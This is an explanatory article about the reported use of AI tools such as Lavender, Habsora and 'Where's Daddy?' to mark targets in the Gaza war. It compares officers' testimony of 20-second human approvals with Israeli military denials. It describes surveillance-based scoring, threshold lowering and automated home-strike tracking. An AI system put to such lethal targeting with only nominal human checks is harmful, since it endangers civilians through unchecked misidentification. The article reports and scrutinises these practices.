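# Reported seconds-long human approval of AI-generated targets in the Gaza war

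## What did the Israeli military use to find targets, and who approves a strike?

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about software called Lavender. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that software selects its targets and says that a trained analyst examines every one.

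Both statements concern the bombing of Gaza after 7 October 2023, when militants led by the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages. Whether the statements contradict each other depends on what the software produces and how many people handle a target after the first person approves it.

### The shortage of targets

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of the targets its intelligence officers had found. Officers who served in those wars told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, no targets of military value remained after ten days in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014 (*‘A mass assassination factory’*, published with Local Call in November 2023). The shortage seems to have returned at once in October 2023. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article by Ben Daniel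 (2026), retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in which the chief of staff told the cabinet, some 48 hours into the war, that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. In that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

*The Human-Machine Team*, published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", had already described the difficulty. Human Rights Watch (2024) names the author as Yossi Sariel, head of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. Israel Hayom (2024) reported that he announced his resignation in September 2024, acknowledging that the unit had failed to give warning of the October attack. In his April report *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham (2024) quotes Sariel on a "human bottleneck" that slows the work both when people search for new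 targets and when they decide whether to approve them. Sariel wrote that however many people a military assigns to the work, they cannot produce enough targets per day in a war. He proposed a "target machine" that would learn from data and produce tens of thousands of targets, while people kept the decision to attack. Such a machine speeds up only the search. If it proposes a hundred times as many targets and people must still approve each one, the military must either add approvers or spend less time on each approval.

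The military first used such a tool, called Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), in May 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time, later said that the military had once created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had advised the Israeli government on targeting, gave a lower figure in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). He said that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Habsora and its companion programs might produce about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times faster. Brumfiel also reports that about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 came from Habsora, far fewer than it would have produced at 100 a day over most of the war. Kochavi may have been counting the whole output of the Targets Administrative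 Division, a unit of hundreds of soldiers that the military set up in 2019 around AI tools.

The strike totals that +972 Magazine collected show how much faster the pace of strikes was in the new war than in the earlier ones. The last column gives daily averages, calculated from the other two.

| War in Gaza | Length in days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | about 155 |
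| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | about 190 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | about 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | about 429 |

It is unclear from these totals how many of the 15,000 targets were first suggested by software, and Brumfiel could not establish the share either. Some were certainly ordinary battlefield targets, because aircraft also bombed in support of troops once the ground invasion began.

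### Three tools

Habsora deals with places. On a web page first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says the tool combines separate sets of data and suggests to an analyst which physical objects deserve a closer look because they may be linked to an armed group. Sources who spoke to +972 Magazine add that it recommended private homes where suspected militants lived. Brumfiel reports that in the 2021 trial, which an American research group documented, the system had plenty of examples of targets but none of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. Without such examples, a system has little from which to learn what a harmless building looks like.

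Abraham's sources said that Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learns the traits of known members, then searches the population for people who share them. Sariel's book lists traits that such a machine might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target, so lowering it marks more people.

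The military describes Lavender more plainly, as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about "operatives in terror organizations", and says that an entry there is not enough to make anyone a target. IEMed (2025), a research institute on Mediterranean affairs, points out that the military has given no access to its systems, so outsiders cannot check either description against the software. However, there is evidence from before the war that the military could rank people in this way. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. He also stressed that "people of flesh and blood" made the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or another built on the same technology,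 which is a reasonable inference. It identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program trains on confirmed cases and on a larger group of people whose status is unknown.

By Abraham's account, the third tool, "Where's Daddy?", follows the phones of marked people and alerts an officer when one of those people enters a given place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works.

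A reviewer has more to check when the proposed target is a person than when it is a building. A building stays in place, so an analyst can check it again in later satellite images, and the main question is what its occupants use it for. For a person, the reviewer must establish at least three things: whether he is a militant, whether the phone under surveillance is his, and whether he is now where the phone is. A mistake about any of them can lead to a strike on the wrong people. The division between the tools is imperfect, because a home becomes a target because of who lives in it, and Mimran told Brumfiel that Habsora's recommendations could include individual fighters.

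Abraham's sources said that before this war the military attacked private homes only when targeting senior commanders. They said an officer first had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. The sources called this process "incrimination". It was slow, but workable for a few dozen names. After 7 October, the same sources said, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

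### The first reports, in November 2023

The public argument began with Habsora, five months before Lavender was known outside the military. On 2 November 2023 the military announced in a post that Habsora allowed "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". An unnamed official promised great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to people not involved. According to Brumfiel's summary, the military also said in the post that the system makes a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to forces in the field. Commanders could receive targets through an app on military smartphones.

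The +972 investigation appeared later that month, based on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It sorts the targets into four groups: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are high-rises and public buildings that, according to the sources, the military bombed chiefly to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. By the military's count, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days.

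A former intelligence officer called the result of using Habsora a "mass assassination factory" in which quantity mattered more than quality. He said a person would look over the targets before each attack but need not spend much time on them. Someone who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division described following a checklist without time to look deeply into a target, and feeling that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Five sources said that each file on a private home included an estimate of how many civilians an attack was likely to kill. One said that a general order called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to strike every target with an estimate of five or fewer.

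The military answered that it attacks military targets and not civilians, and that Hamas uses the population as a human shield. The magazine's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians. The two sides did not differ on speed, but the anonymous officers disputed the quality of the work done at that speed, and only the military holds the files that could settle the dispute. The military has since described its tools more carefully. In 2023 an official said they "produce targets", but the military later wrote on a web page that they cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

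### From information to attack

The military's published account and its statements to the press give roughly this order of steps:

1. Intelligence units gather information from satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, informants, sensors, captured documents and open sources. Habsora and Lavender work on material of this kind.
2. An analyst examines the information, including anything the software has suggested, and proposes a target.
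3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the proposal. Nobody has yet decided to attack.
4. Planners estimate how many civilians the attack would kill. The Hebrew term for such harm is *nezek agavi*, collateral damage, and soldiers shorten it to NAZA. The choice of weapon can change the figure, and so can the direction of the attack, as the cyber intelligence specialist Matías Rott explains in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*: a bomb from one side may endanger a neighbouring house, a bomb from the other only open ground.
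5. Military lawyers advise. Their part, and that of air force operations officers, is the subject of The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, which relies on information from the military.
6. An operational commander, who does not belong to the team that identified the target, decides whether to strike.
7. The air force attacks, unless someone calls it off. The Jerusalem Post learned of cases in which crews diverted missiles already in flight because civilians had appeared.

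Steps four to six overlap in practice. The military's page lists an assessment of expected civilian harm between the commander's approval and the attack, but +972's sources found an estimate already in the target file.

Several people handle each target, so the military spends more time on it than any one of them does. The officer who spoke of 20 seconds was describing his own check, "at this stage", and added that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. The military bases much of its defence on this point. In October 2026 it replied to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor with testimony from intelligence personnel. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports the military's argument that the interviewees usually knew only the "limited, initial stages" of a much broader process. The day before that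 reply, a military source had described a process of several stages to Mena-Watch for its German-language article *»NAZA« widerlegt* (2026). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes two Israeli academics, Mimran and Gal Dahan, who had called the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, began from a similar view of Habsora, but its author concedes that the later reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions.

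The later stages do not settle the complaint, because they address different questions. A collateral damage estimate counts the people around the marked man. It may take an hour and be entirely sound without establishing whether he is a militant. If the analyst mistakes him for one and nobody later rechecks, every later calculation weighs civilian deaths against a military advantage that does not exist.

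### Human control and the law of war

Lavender and Habsora are target-recommendation systems, which suggest people or places to attack and leave the decision to a person. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, classes Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as AI decision-support systems, a broader category that includes target-recommendation systems. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, says the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, a point on which critics and the military agree. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* bases its case against Israeli commanders on the fact that people run these systems and decide how to use them.

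Engineers and diplomats use the term "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it happens. The term does not specify how long the person must look, what information they must have, or whether they can realistically refuse, so a 20-second check qualifies. Many states and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control" over force, by which they mean substantial control rather than a formality. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. One reason for wanting more than a signature is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Mimran told Brumfiel that officers under pressure may come to feel that "life will be much easier if we flow with the machine".

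The law of war binds whoever approves a strike, whether or not they use software. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimize civilian harm, including checking that the target is what they believe it to be. If the testimony is accurate, the 20-second check was when an officer applied the rule of distinction to a particular man.

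## What did the 2024 reports say about approval in seconds?

The 20-second figure comes from one senior Israeli intelligence officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B. The military drafted him immediately after 7 October 2023, and he served in a target operations room. He was one of six officers who spoke to Abraham for the Lavender report of 3 April 2024. All six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find people for the military to kill. Abraham identifies some of them by an initial, from A. to E., but attributes many statements only to "a source", so readers often cannot tell whether two statements come from the same person.

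The Guardian ran its own story on the same day. In *‘The machine did it coldly’*, McKernan and Davies (2024) reported that Israel had used Lavender to identify 37,000 targets, and that the sources said they had permission to kill civilians while pursuing low-ranking militants. According to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. Both stories rely on the same six sources, so the Guardian's story does not corroborate +972's.

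+972 Magazine modified the page with Abraham's article in February 2026, but the opening summary, which contains the 20-second figure, is the same as in copies from 2024.

### From surveillance data to a score

The sources said Lavender analyses information that Israeli mass surveillance has collected on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Abraham does not list the data. Sariel's book, which describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, comes closest to a list. It recommends collecting phone contacts, photographs, social media connections and battlefield information, the more varied the better. Sariel writes of "hundreds and thousands" of features, or measurable traits. People choose the first features, and over time the program finds others by itself. If Lavender follows this design, an officer who wanted to know why a man had a high score might find no answer he could check.

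If Human Rights Watch is right that Lavender relies on positive-unlabelled learning, its scores from 1 to 100 should be interpreted with care. An ordinary classifier would learn from confirmed militants and confirmed civilians. Lavender would have only confirmed militants and an unlabelled population that includes militants nobody has identified. It could learn who resembles the confirmed militants, but to turn that resemblance into a probability, its designers would also have to estimate how many unidentified militants there are. Human Rights Watch says this process depends heavily on guesswork when so much of the data about a large population is unconfirmed.

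The NZ Herald describes the output as a percentage score for how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Officers may see it displayed that way, but neither the newspaper nor Abraham offers evidence that about 80 of every 100 people with a score of 80 are militants.

The scores also depend on whom the developers counted as a known member. One of Abraham's sources had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender. He said the team included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he does not consider militants, in the training data, and used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to cover civil defence workers. In his view, this made the program more likely to select civilians by mistake. A program trained on the calling habits of rescue workers will find other people with similar habits, many of whom will have nothing to do with fighting.

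### Moving the threshold

B. said the number of marked people "changed all the time" because it depended on where officers set the threshold. On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and superiors shouted at them to bring more targets.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and another 15,000 score between 80 and 90. If officers lower the threshold from 90 to 80, the list grows from 10,000 names to 25,000, although nobody has learned anything new about any of these people. The added 15,000 resemble known militants less closely than the first 10,000 do, so the officers should expect a larger share of mistakes among them.

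B. said the list also grew because the military at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then began to list civil defence staff and police officers. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on such people, who help the Hamas government but "don't really endanger soldiers". Unlike a lower threshold, which adds people identified with less confidence, a broader definition can add police officers whom the program identifies with high confidence.

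Four of the sources told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. The count changed over time, and B. said this was the highest number of potential targets the system had produced. It equals about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. The figure counts the people Lavender marked, not the people the military attacked, for which Abraham has no figure beyond B.'s "thousands". The military denied that any such kill list existed.

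In +972 Magazine's late 2025 podcast interview, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham called the threshold arbitrary. B.'s account is more specific and in some ways more troubling, because B. described a threshold that depended on the demand for targets.

### The sample that opened the way

For about the first two weeks of the war, the sources said, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. Because of that result, the military allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. From then on, the sources said, when Lavender marked someone, officers had to treat this essentially as an order, and they were not required to find out why the program had marked the person or to look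 at the raw intelligence.

The sample of 300 people was adequate, since chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than three or four percentage points. It is much harder to know what the 90 percent measured, because Abraham does not report who judged each case, on what evidence, or what they accepted as affiliation.

The article can be read in two ways. The checkers tested whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but Abraham explains the remaining 10 percent as people who "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman on its payroll could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers counted such policemen as correct results, more than 10 percent of the sample was outside the military wing. If they counted them as errors, Abraham's explanation holds. One source complained that the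 boundary was vague, and asked whether an unpaid helper or a former member was a Hamas operative.

The result also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Abraham does not say what that threshold was, or whether anyone repeated the check after officers lowered it.

His sources explained what caused many of the false positives. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. It also marked residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a device that had once belonged to one. B. said most of the mistakes happened when a man from Hamas had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the military then bombed that person at home with his family. The sample may have missed such mistakes, because a checker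 who asked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas would have answered yes even if somebody else was carrying the phone.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One said there was no "zero-error" policy and that the military treated mistakes statistically, so an officer who was unsure about one case could rely on the system being right in general. Another argued that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time only for a senior commander. For a junior militant, he said, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", and he accepted that civilians would die and that some attacks would be mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

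B.'s comparison has some merit. Angry and exhausted people also misidentify targets, and Abraham gives no error rate for the older manual method to compare with Lavender's 10 percent. But an error rate for the whole list doesn't show which names are wrong, so an officer who relies on it has no more reason to doubt one man than another unless he looks at the evidence about each.

### What B. said about the time

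B. said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", and of his own checks he said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". At first, he said, officers checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but at some point they came to rely on it and "only checked that [the target] was a man". He handled dozens of targets a day in this way and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If Lavender had marked someone and B. had confirmed that he was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

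The condition at the end is missing from the article's opening summary. Abraham writes there that a source devoted about 20 seconds to each target "before authorizing a bombing", which makes the check sound like the last step before the attack.

Some later coverage also obscured how many people had given a figure. TRT World attributed the 20-second remark to one officer and the remark that "the machine did it coldly" to another, although Abraham's article attributes both to B. Common Dreams quoted both passages about time and correctly attributed them to B. Both time figures are B's estimates of his own work, and they differ about as much as one would expect when somebody speaks loosely in one sentence and more carefully in another.

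More sources describe what the check involved than how long it took. Several sources told Abraham that, before the military bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, the only human check required was whether the marked person was male. The reasoning was that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

B. added that it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He apparently listened to the phone's user, live or on a recording, though Abraham does not describe what material officers had. This check would catch a militant's wife using his phone, but it would miss the cases B. called the most common, because a son old enough to have a man's voice, a brother or a male stranger would all pass. The sources told Abraham that there was no mechanism for detecting a civilian man whom Lavender had marked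 in error. The check did not reliably exclude minors either. One source said Lavender marked some of them, since militants were normally over 17 but "that was not a condition".

By B.'s figures, checking three dozen targets at 20 seconds each would take about 12 minutes, and checking 90 would take about half an hour, so the checks alone would not have filled his working day. Abraham does not say what else B. did during his shift, so B. may not have had hours to spare. But B. himself explained the 20-second checks by saying that confirming a man's sex "was enough".

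B. also made a statement that seems to conflict with this routine. He said "we didn't go through them one by one" when speaking of houses that the air force bombed at five in the morning. He explained that officers put everyone into automated systems, and that a marked person became a target as soon as he was at home. Taken literally, this means that officers didn't spend even 20 seconds on each person. He may have meant that nobody weighed the evidence on each man, which would fit with a quick check of the voice. Or he may have been describing another period, since he said the practice changed. Abraham prints both statements without reconciling them.

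### The stages after the check

Abraham's sources said the collateral damage check that B. mentioned was largely automatic. Software used the size of a house and a list of its residents to estimate how many people had lived there before the war. It then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. If the military believed that half of the neighbourhood's residents had left, a house with ten occupants was counted as having five.

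The sources said that, to save time, nobody watched the house to see who was there. One recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Officers compared the estimated civilian deaths with a limit the military had set in advance for junior militants.

Finding targets at home was also partly automatic. One source with knowledge of "Where's Daddy?" described copying names from Lavender's lists into the tracking system, hundreds at a time, and waiting to see whom they could kill. Another said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time but seemed a serious decision in retrospect, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

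The alert could be hours old when the bomb fell. One officer recalled a man who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force bombed the house at three in the morning, he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a private home whose intended target turned out to be absent. One source said officers only sometimes checked the location again.

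In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to the phone calls of bereaved relatives after a strike to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The sources said that in this war the military dropped this check for junior militants whom AI had marked. As a result, the sources did not know how many civilians each strike had killed, or even whether it had killed the marked man. The military also lost a chance to discover that it had attacked the wrong person, which might have shown whether the 90 percent accuracy found in the sample still held.

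### The procedure for senior commanders

The sources compared the short check with the older process of "incrimination", in which an officer built a case against one man at a time. Under the rules of the military's International Law Department, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the military could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. The officers considered this an "especially brutal" way to kill someone and said the military therefore used to mark such people very carefully. The table compares the two procedures as the sources described them.

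| Task | Senior commanders in earlier wars | Junior militants marked by Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing who he is | An officer cross-checks evidence of his rank in the military wing | Lavender gives a score above the threshold; an officer checks that he is male |
| Finding him at home | An officer finds his address and contact details, then establishes when he is in | Software links him to a family house and sends an alert when he enters |
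| Counting the people inside | Staff spend a long time verifying the number | Software estimates it from pre-war residents and evacuation rates |
| Checking the result | Staff find out whether he died and how many civilians died with him | The air force reports whether the building is destroyed |

Abraham calls the older process lengthy but doesn't say how long it took, so readers can't tell from his article how many times faster the new one was. The comparison is also between people of different rank. In earlier wars the military did not mark junior militants for attack in their homes, so it had no slower procedure for them that Lavender could replace. Much of the older care seems to have continued for senior commanders. The officer who defended using the lists still thought a commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, and another source said that checks after a strike continued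 for senior targets.

### Which weeks of the war

The sources agreed that the practice took place early in the war but disagreed about when it began and ended. Approval to adopt the lists came about two weeks into the war, or around 21 October 2023. By then officers had entered "several thousand" people into tracking systems such as "Where's Daddy?". These were members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that the tracking list did not include everyone Lavender had marked, "tens of thousands" of people, until a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades were entering Gaza.

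E., however, said that the massive bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly because the military wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If so, it ended about when the others said the military first let officers adopt the lists automatically. B.'s account doesn't settle the timing. He described a limit on civilian deaths for AI-marked junior militants that already applied in the first week, before that approval, and he also recalled a strike on a battalion commander on 2 December. E. may have seen only part of the operation, or one of the officers may have misremembered the dates. The abridged Spanish version that Abraham authorised keeps the 20-second figure and the approval after two weeks but leaves out E.'s statement, so its readers would not notice the conflict.

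B. did not date his own 20-second checks. He probably made them in late October 2023 or later, because he said that officers did more checking at first and stopped once they trusted the system. The sources said that by April 2024 the military was no longer producing large numbers of junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure. The software that linked men to their families' houses also no longer worked well, because most homes in Gaza were destroyed or damaged and almost the whole population had moved.

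In the late 2025 podcast, however, Abraham said that for many months, checking a person's sex remained the only supervision apart from the collateral damage estimate. His original article does not support a period that long for the mass bombing of junior militants. It was published less than six months after the lists were approved, and the practice had stopped by then. He may have learned more from later interviews, or he may have meant that the rule stayed in force while officers applied it to far fewer people.

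## What has the Israeli military denied?

On the evening of 3 April 2024, the day the reports appeared, the Israeli military said that it does not use AI to designate people as targets for strikes, according to The Washington Times (2024). The military sent its reply to the Guardian and published nearly all of it on the IDF website. The reply refers to "your questions", so the military was answering a newspaper's questions and not Abraham's finished article.

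The Guardian's copy of the military's response, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence that is missing from the military's own version. In it the military called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected "a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law". A claim of the second kind may still accurately describe what an officer did, and the military did not say which claims were of which kind.

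The Israeli military said it had no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a ...". ThePrint, citing CNN, noted that the military did not dispute Lavender's existence. The military said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and was not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied having "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

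In its reply, the military said that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and that its legal policy on this "did not change during the course of the war". This does not contradict any of the testimony. Abraham's sources said the military had begun to bomb the homes of junior militants as well as senior commanders, a change in practice that it could make without changing its view of the law.

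On 7 April a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, wrote on social media that Lavender was "a mere database" similar to those of other militaries. UPI (2024) reported his post but argued that, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. Shoshani also wrote that an analyst must examine each case independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve the target. Those steps would clearly separate the database from a list of targets if done properly, but would barely do so if the only check is that the man is male.

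### The page on Habsora and Lavender

The military gives its longest explanation on the IDF web page of 18 June 2024. It linked to this page in its first reply to the film *NAZA* on 11 September 2026, and updated the page on 19 October. The page gives the date of the update but doesn't list the changes, so it is unclear which sentences date from 2024.

On the page, the military calls two media claims "completely false": that Habsora and Lavender use AI to select targets autonomously, and that the military uses them to carry out strikes that break international law. Abraham's sources said something somewhat different from the first claim. They described people who approved targets while checking very little. Their testimony could be true even if, as the military insists, a person approved every target.

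The table compares the main reported claims with the military's answers in the April reply and on the page. The last column shows whether each answer is about what happened or what the rules require.

| Reported claim | The military's answer | Fact or rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AI identifies people as likely militants | April: no AI system identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. Page: the tools do not "autonomously select targets for attack" | Fact, but the later denial is much narrower |
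| Lavender is a system that scores residents | April: "simply a database". Page: "a general-purpose database" | Fact |
| Its output was a list of people to attack | Both: it is not a list of "confirmed military operatives" eligible to attack | Fact |
| A mark was enough once an officer had checked that the person was male | April: analysts must examine each target independently. Page: an entry "cannot be solely relied upon" | Rule |
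| An officer's quick approval opened the way to a strike, subject to a collateral damage check | Page: operational commanders approve strikes, and intelligence analysts do not | Fact |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | No answer about time | Neither |

The third denial covers only "confirmed" names, so it could still be true if Lavender contained tens of thousands of unconfirmed ones. Abraham's sources also described the marked people as suspects, but they disputed whether anyone confirmed the suspicion before the air force attacked.

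A database can also hold predictions. A bank may keep its customers' names, addresses and credit scores in one database, although a separate program calculates the scores. Lavender could likewise store a score for each resident beside the intelligence reports about him. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the word "database" whether such scores exist. The military does not mention scores or thresholds in either document.

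The rule against relying solely on an entry is weaker than it may sound. An officer who also hears a man's voice on the phone has a second piece of information, so he is literally no longer relying on the entry alone. But the military's description of the analyst's work shows that it intends something more demanding.

### The procedure the military describes

The Intelligence Directorate's standard operating procedure binds all of the military's intelligence officers. According to the summary on the page, it permits strikes on objects that make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use. It also permits strikes on people who belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or who take a direct part in hostilities. Under this definition, a police officer does not become a target merely because the Hamas government employs him.

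A trained and authorised analyst must decide whether a person or object meets the definition. The military says that when Habsora suggests a building, the analyst must examine the basis and validity of the suggestion, look at its sources, and consider any relevant additional information. The page has no similar account of what an analyst does with a name in Lavender, although the military says the same general rules apply to both tools. The military says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, but not who verifies it or how.

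The check that B. described could not meet these requirements. The analyst has to establish whether the person using a phone belongs to an armed group, and the check established only that person's sex. Either someone else examined the evidence of membership, or the officers relied on Lavender's marking of the person as a member.

An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's proposal. The military does not explain whether this officer must go through all the evidence again or only confirm that the analyst has completed the file.

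An operational commander decides whether to strike, after receiving information and advice from several professions and weighing operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations. The procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and harm to civilians. The military also says, in a list of questions and answers, that an assessment of distinction takes place before approval. This gives people outside the intelligence team a formal opportunity to notice that a target is not a militant, but whether they could use it depends on what they see. A lawyer who receives only the analyst's conclusion that a man is a militant can apply the law to that conclusion but cannot discover that it is wrong.

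Neither document gives the time an analyst spends on a target, a minimum time, or the share of proposals that officers and commanders reject. Opinio Juris reports that Mimran has said lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets the software proposed, but he gives no number. Even a rough rejection rate would be useful. If intelligence officers rejected almost none of the people Lavender marked, their approval changed little, however long it took. If they rejected one in ten, they were at least finding about as many problems as the early sample's 90 percent accuracy would predict.

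### Rules and practice

Much of the official account describes what the rules require. The military says that analysts "must" examine targets independently, and that its regulations "do not permit" technology to identify targets in place of people. These rules are relevant evidence, because soldiers usually know their orders and officers who ignore them risk punishment. But the rules do not show whether a particular person followed them, and B. was describing what he did.

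On the page, the military refers to the regulations "in force" and says that it reviews and updates the procedure as needed. It does not say which wording applied in late October 2023, around the time when Abraham's sources said the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists. Some of its statements cover the whole war, including one that Ben Kimon reports from its reply to *NAZA*, that AI "has never independently selected targets". But that statement, too, is about AI selecting targets without people.

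The military's wording on civilian harm shifted from describing what it does towards describing what its rules require. In April 2024 it said that its assessments for individual strikes "are not made categorically". On the page it says that such assessments "are to be made in relation to each specific strike". The change may be only editorial. But if officers applied a fixed limit on civilian deaths to every junior militant, as Abraham's sources said, the April sentence was wrong, while the later one could still be correct as a description of the rules.

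On the page, the military does state as fact that an analyst "always" identifies the target, and that the officers who identify targets do not also decide to strike them. The second statement fits B.'s account, since he said that permission to bomb still depended on a further check. Whether the first fits depends on whether identifying a target means accepting a name after hearing a man's voice, which B. did dozens of times a day, or carrying out the examination that the military describes for Habsora, which he did for none of those names.

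### The colonel's talk

Outsiders can use a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University to test the military's denial that AI predicts who is a militant. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, known publicly as Colonel Yoav, gave the lecture, and the Guardian reported on it on 11 April 2024, eight days after the denial.

He outlined the method in some detail, as The Jerusalem Post reported at the time:

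1. The staff take "original subgroups" of people.
2. They work out the close circle of personal connections around them.
3. They calculate relevant features.
4. They rank the results and set thresholds.
5. They use feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm.

The colonel said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the 2021 war in Gaza, and that producing that many had previously taken almost a year at times. The methods had also helped the military find at least two commanders, one from a missile squad and one from an anti-tank missile unit. The staff updated their systems 150 times in ten days.

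Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* adds that the tool starts from a list of people the military has already incriminated. It then finds other dangerous people within seconds, a task the colonel said once took hundreds of investigators weeks. According to Human Rights Watch, he described the tool in his presentation as being "for finding new terrorists". A program that ranks people by their likeness to known militants to find new ones is meant to predict who is a militant.

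The military's April 2024 denial covered any AI system of this kind, so its defenders cannot defend the denial by arguing that the colonel's tool may not have been Lavender, a possibility that Human Rights Watch allows for. They could argue instead that the military had stopped using the tool by then, since it said only that it "does not use" such a system. But the colonel had called the tool one of the most significant his unit was operating in February 2023, eight months before the war, and the military did not say that it had since withdrawn it.

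A better answer comes from Ynet's report of the same talk, in which the colonel said the system picked out leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". If everyone in the pool was already a known militant, the software was predicting rank. It might have learned the habits of known rocket commanders and then searched the other militants for similar habits. Positive-unlabelled learning, the method Human Rights Watch identified, could be used for this just as well as for searching a whole population. On this reading, the talk and the April denial are both accurate.

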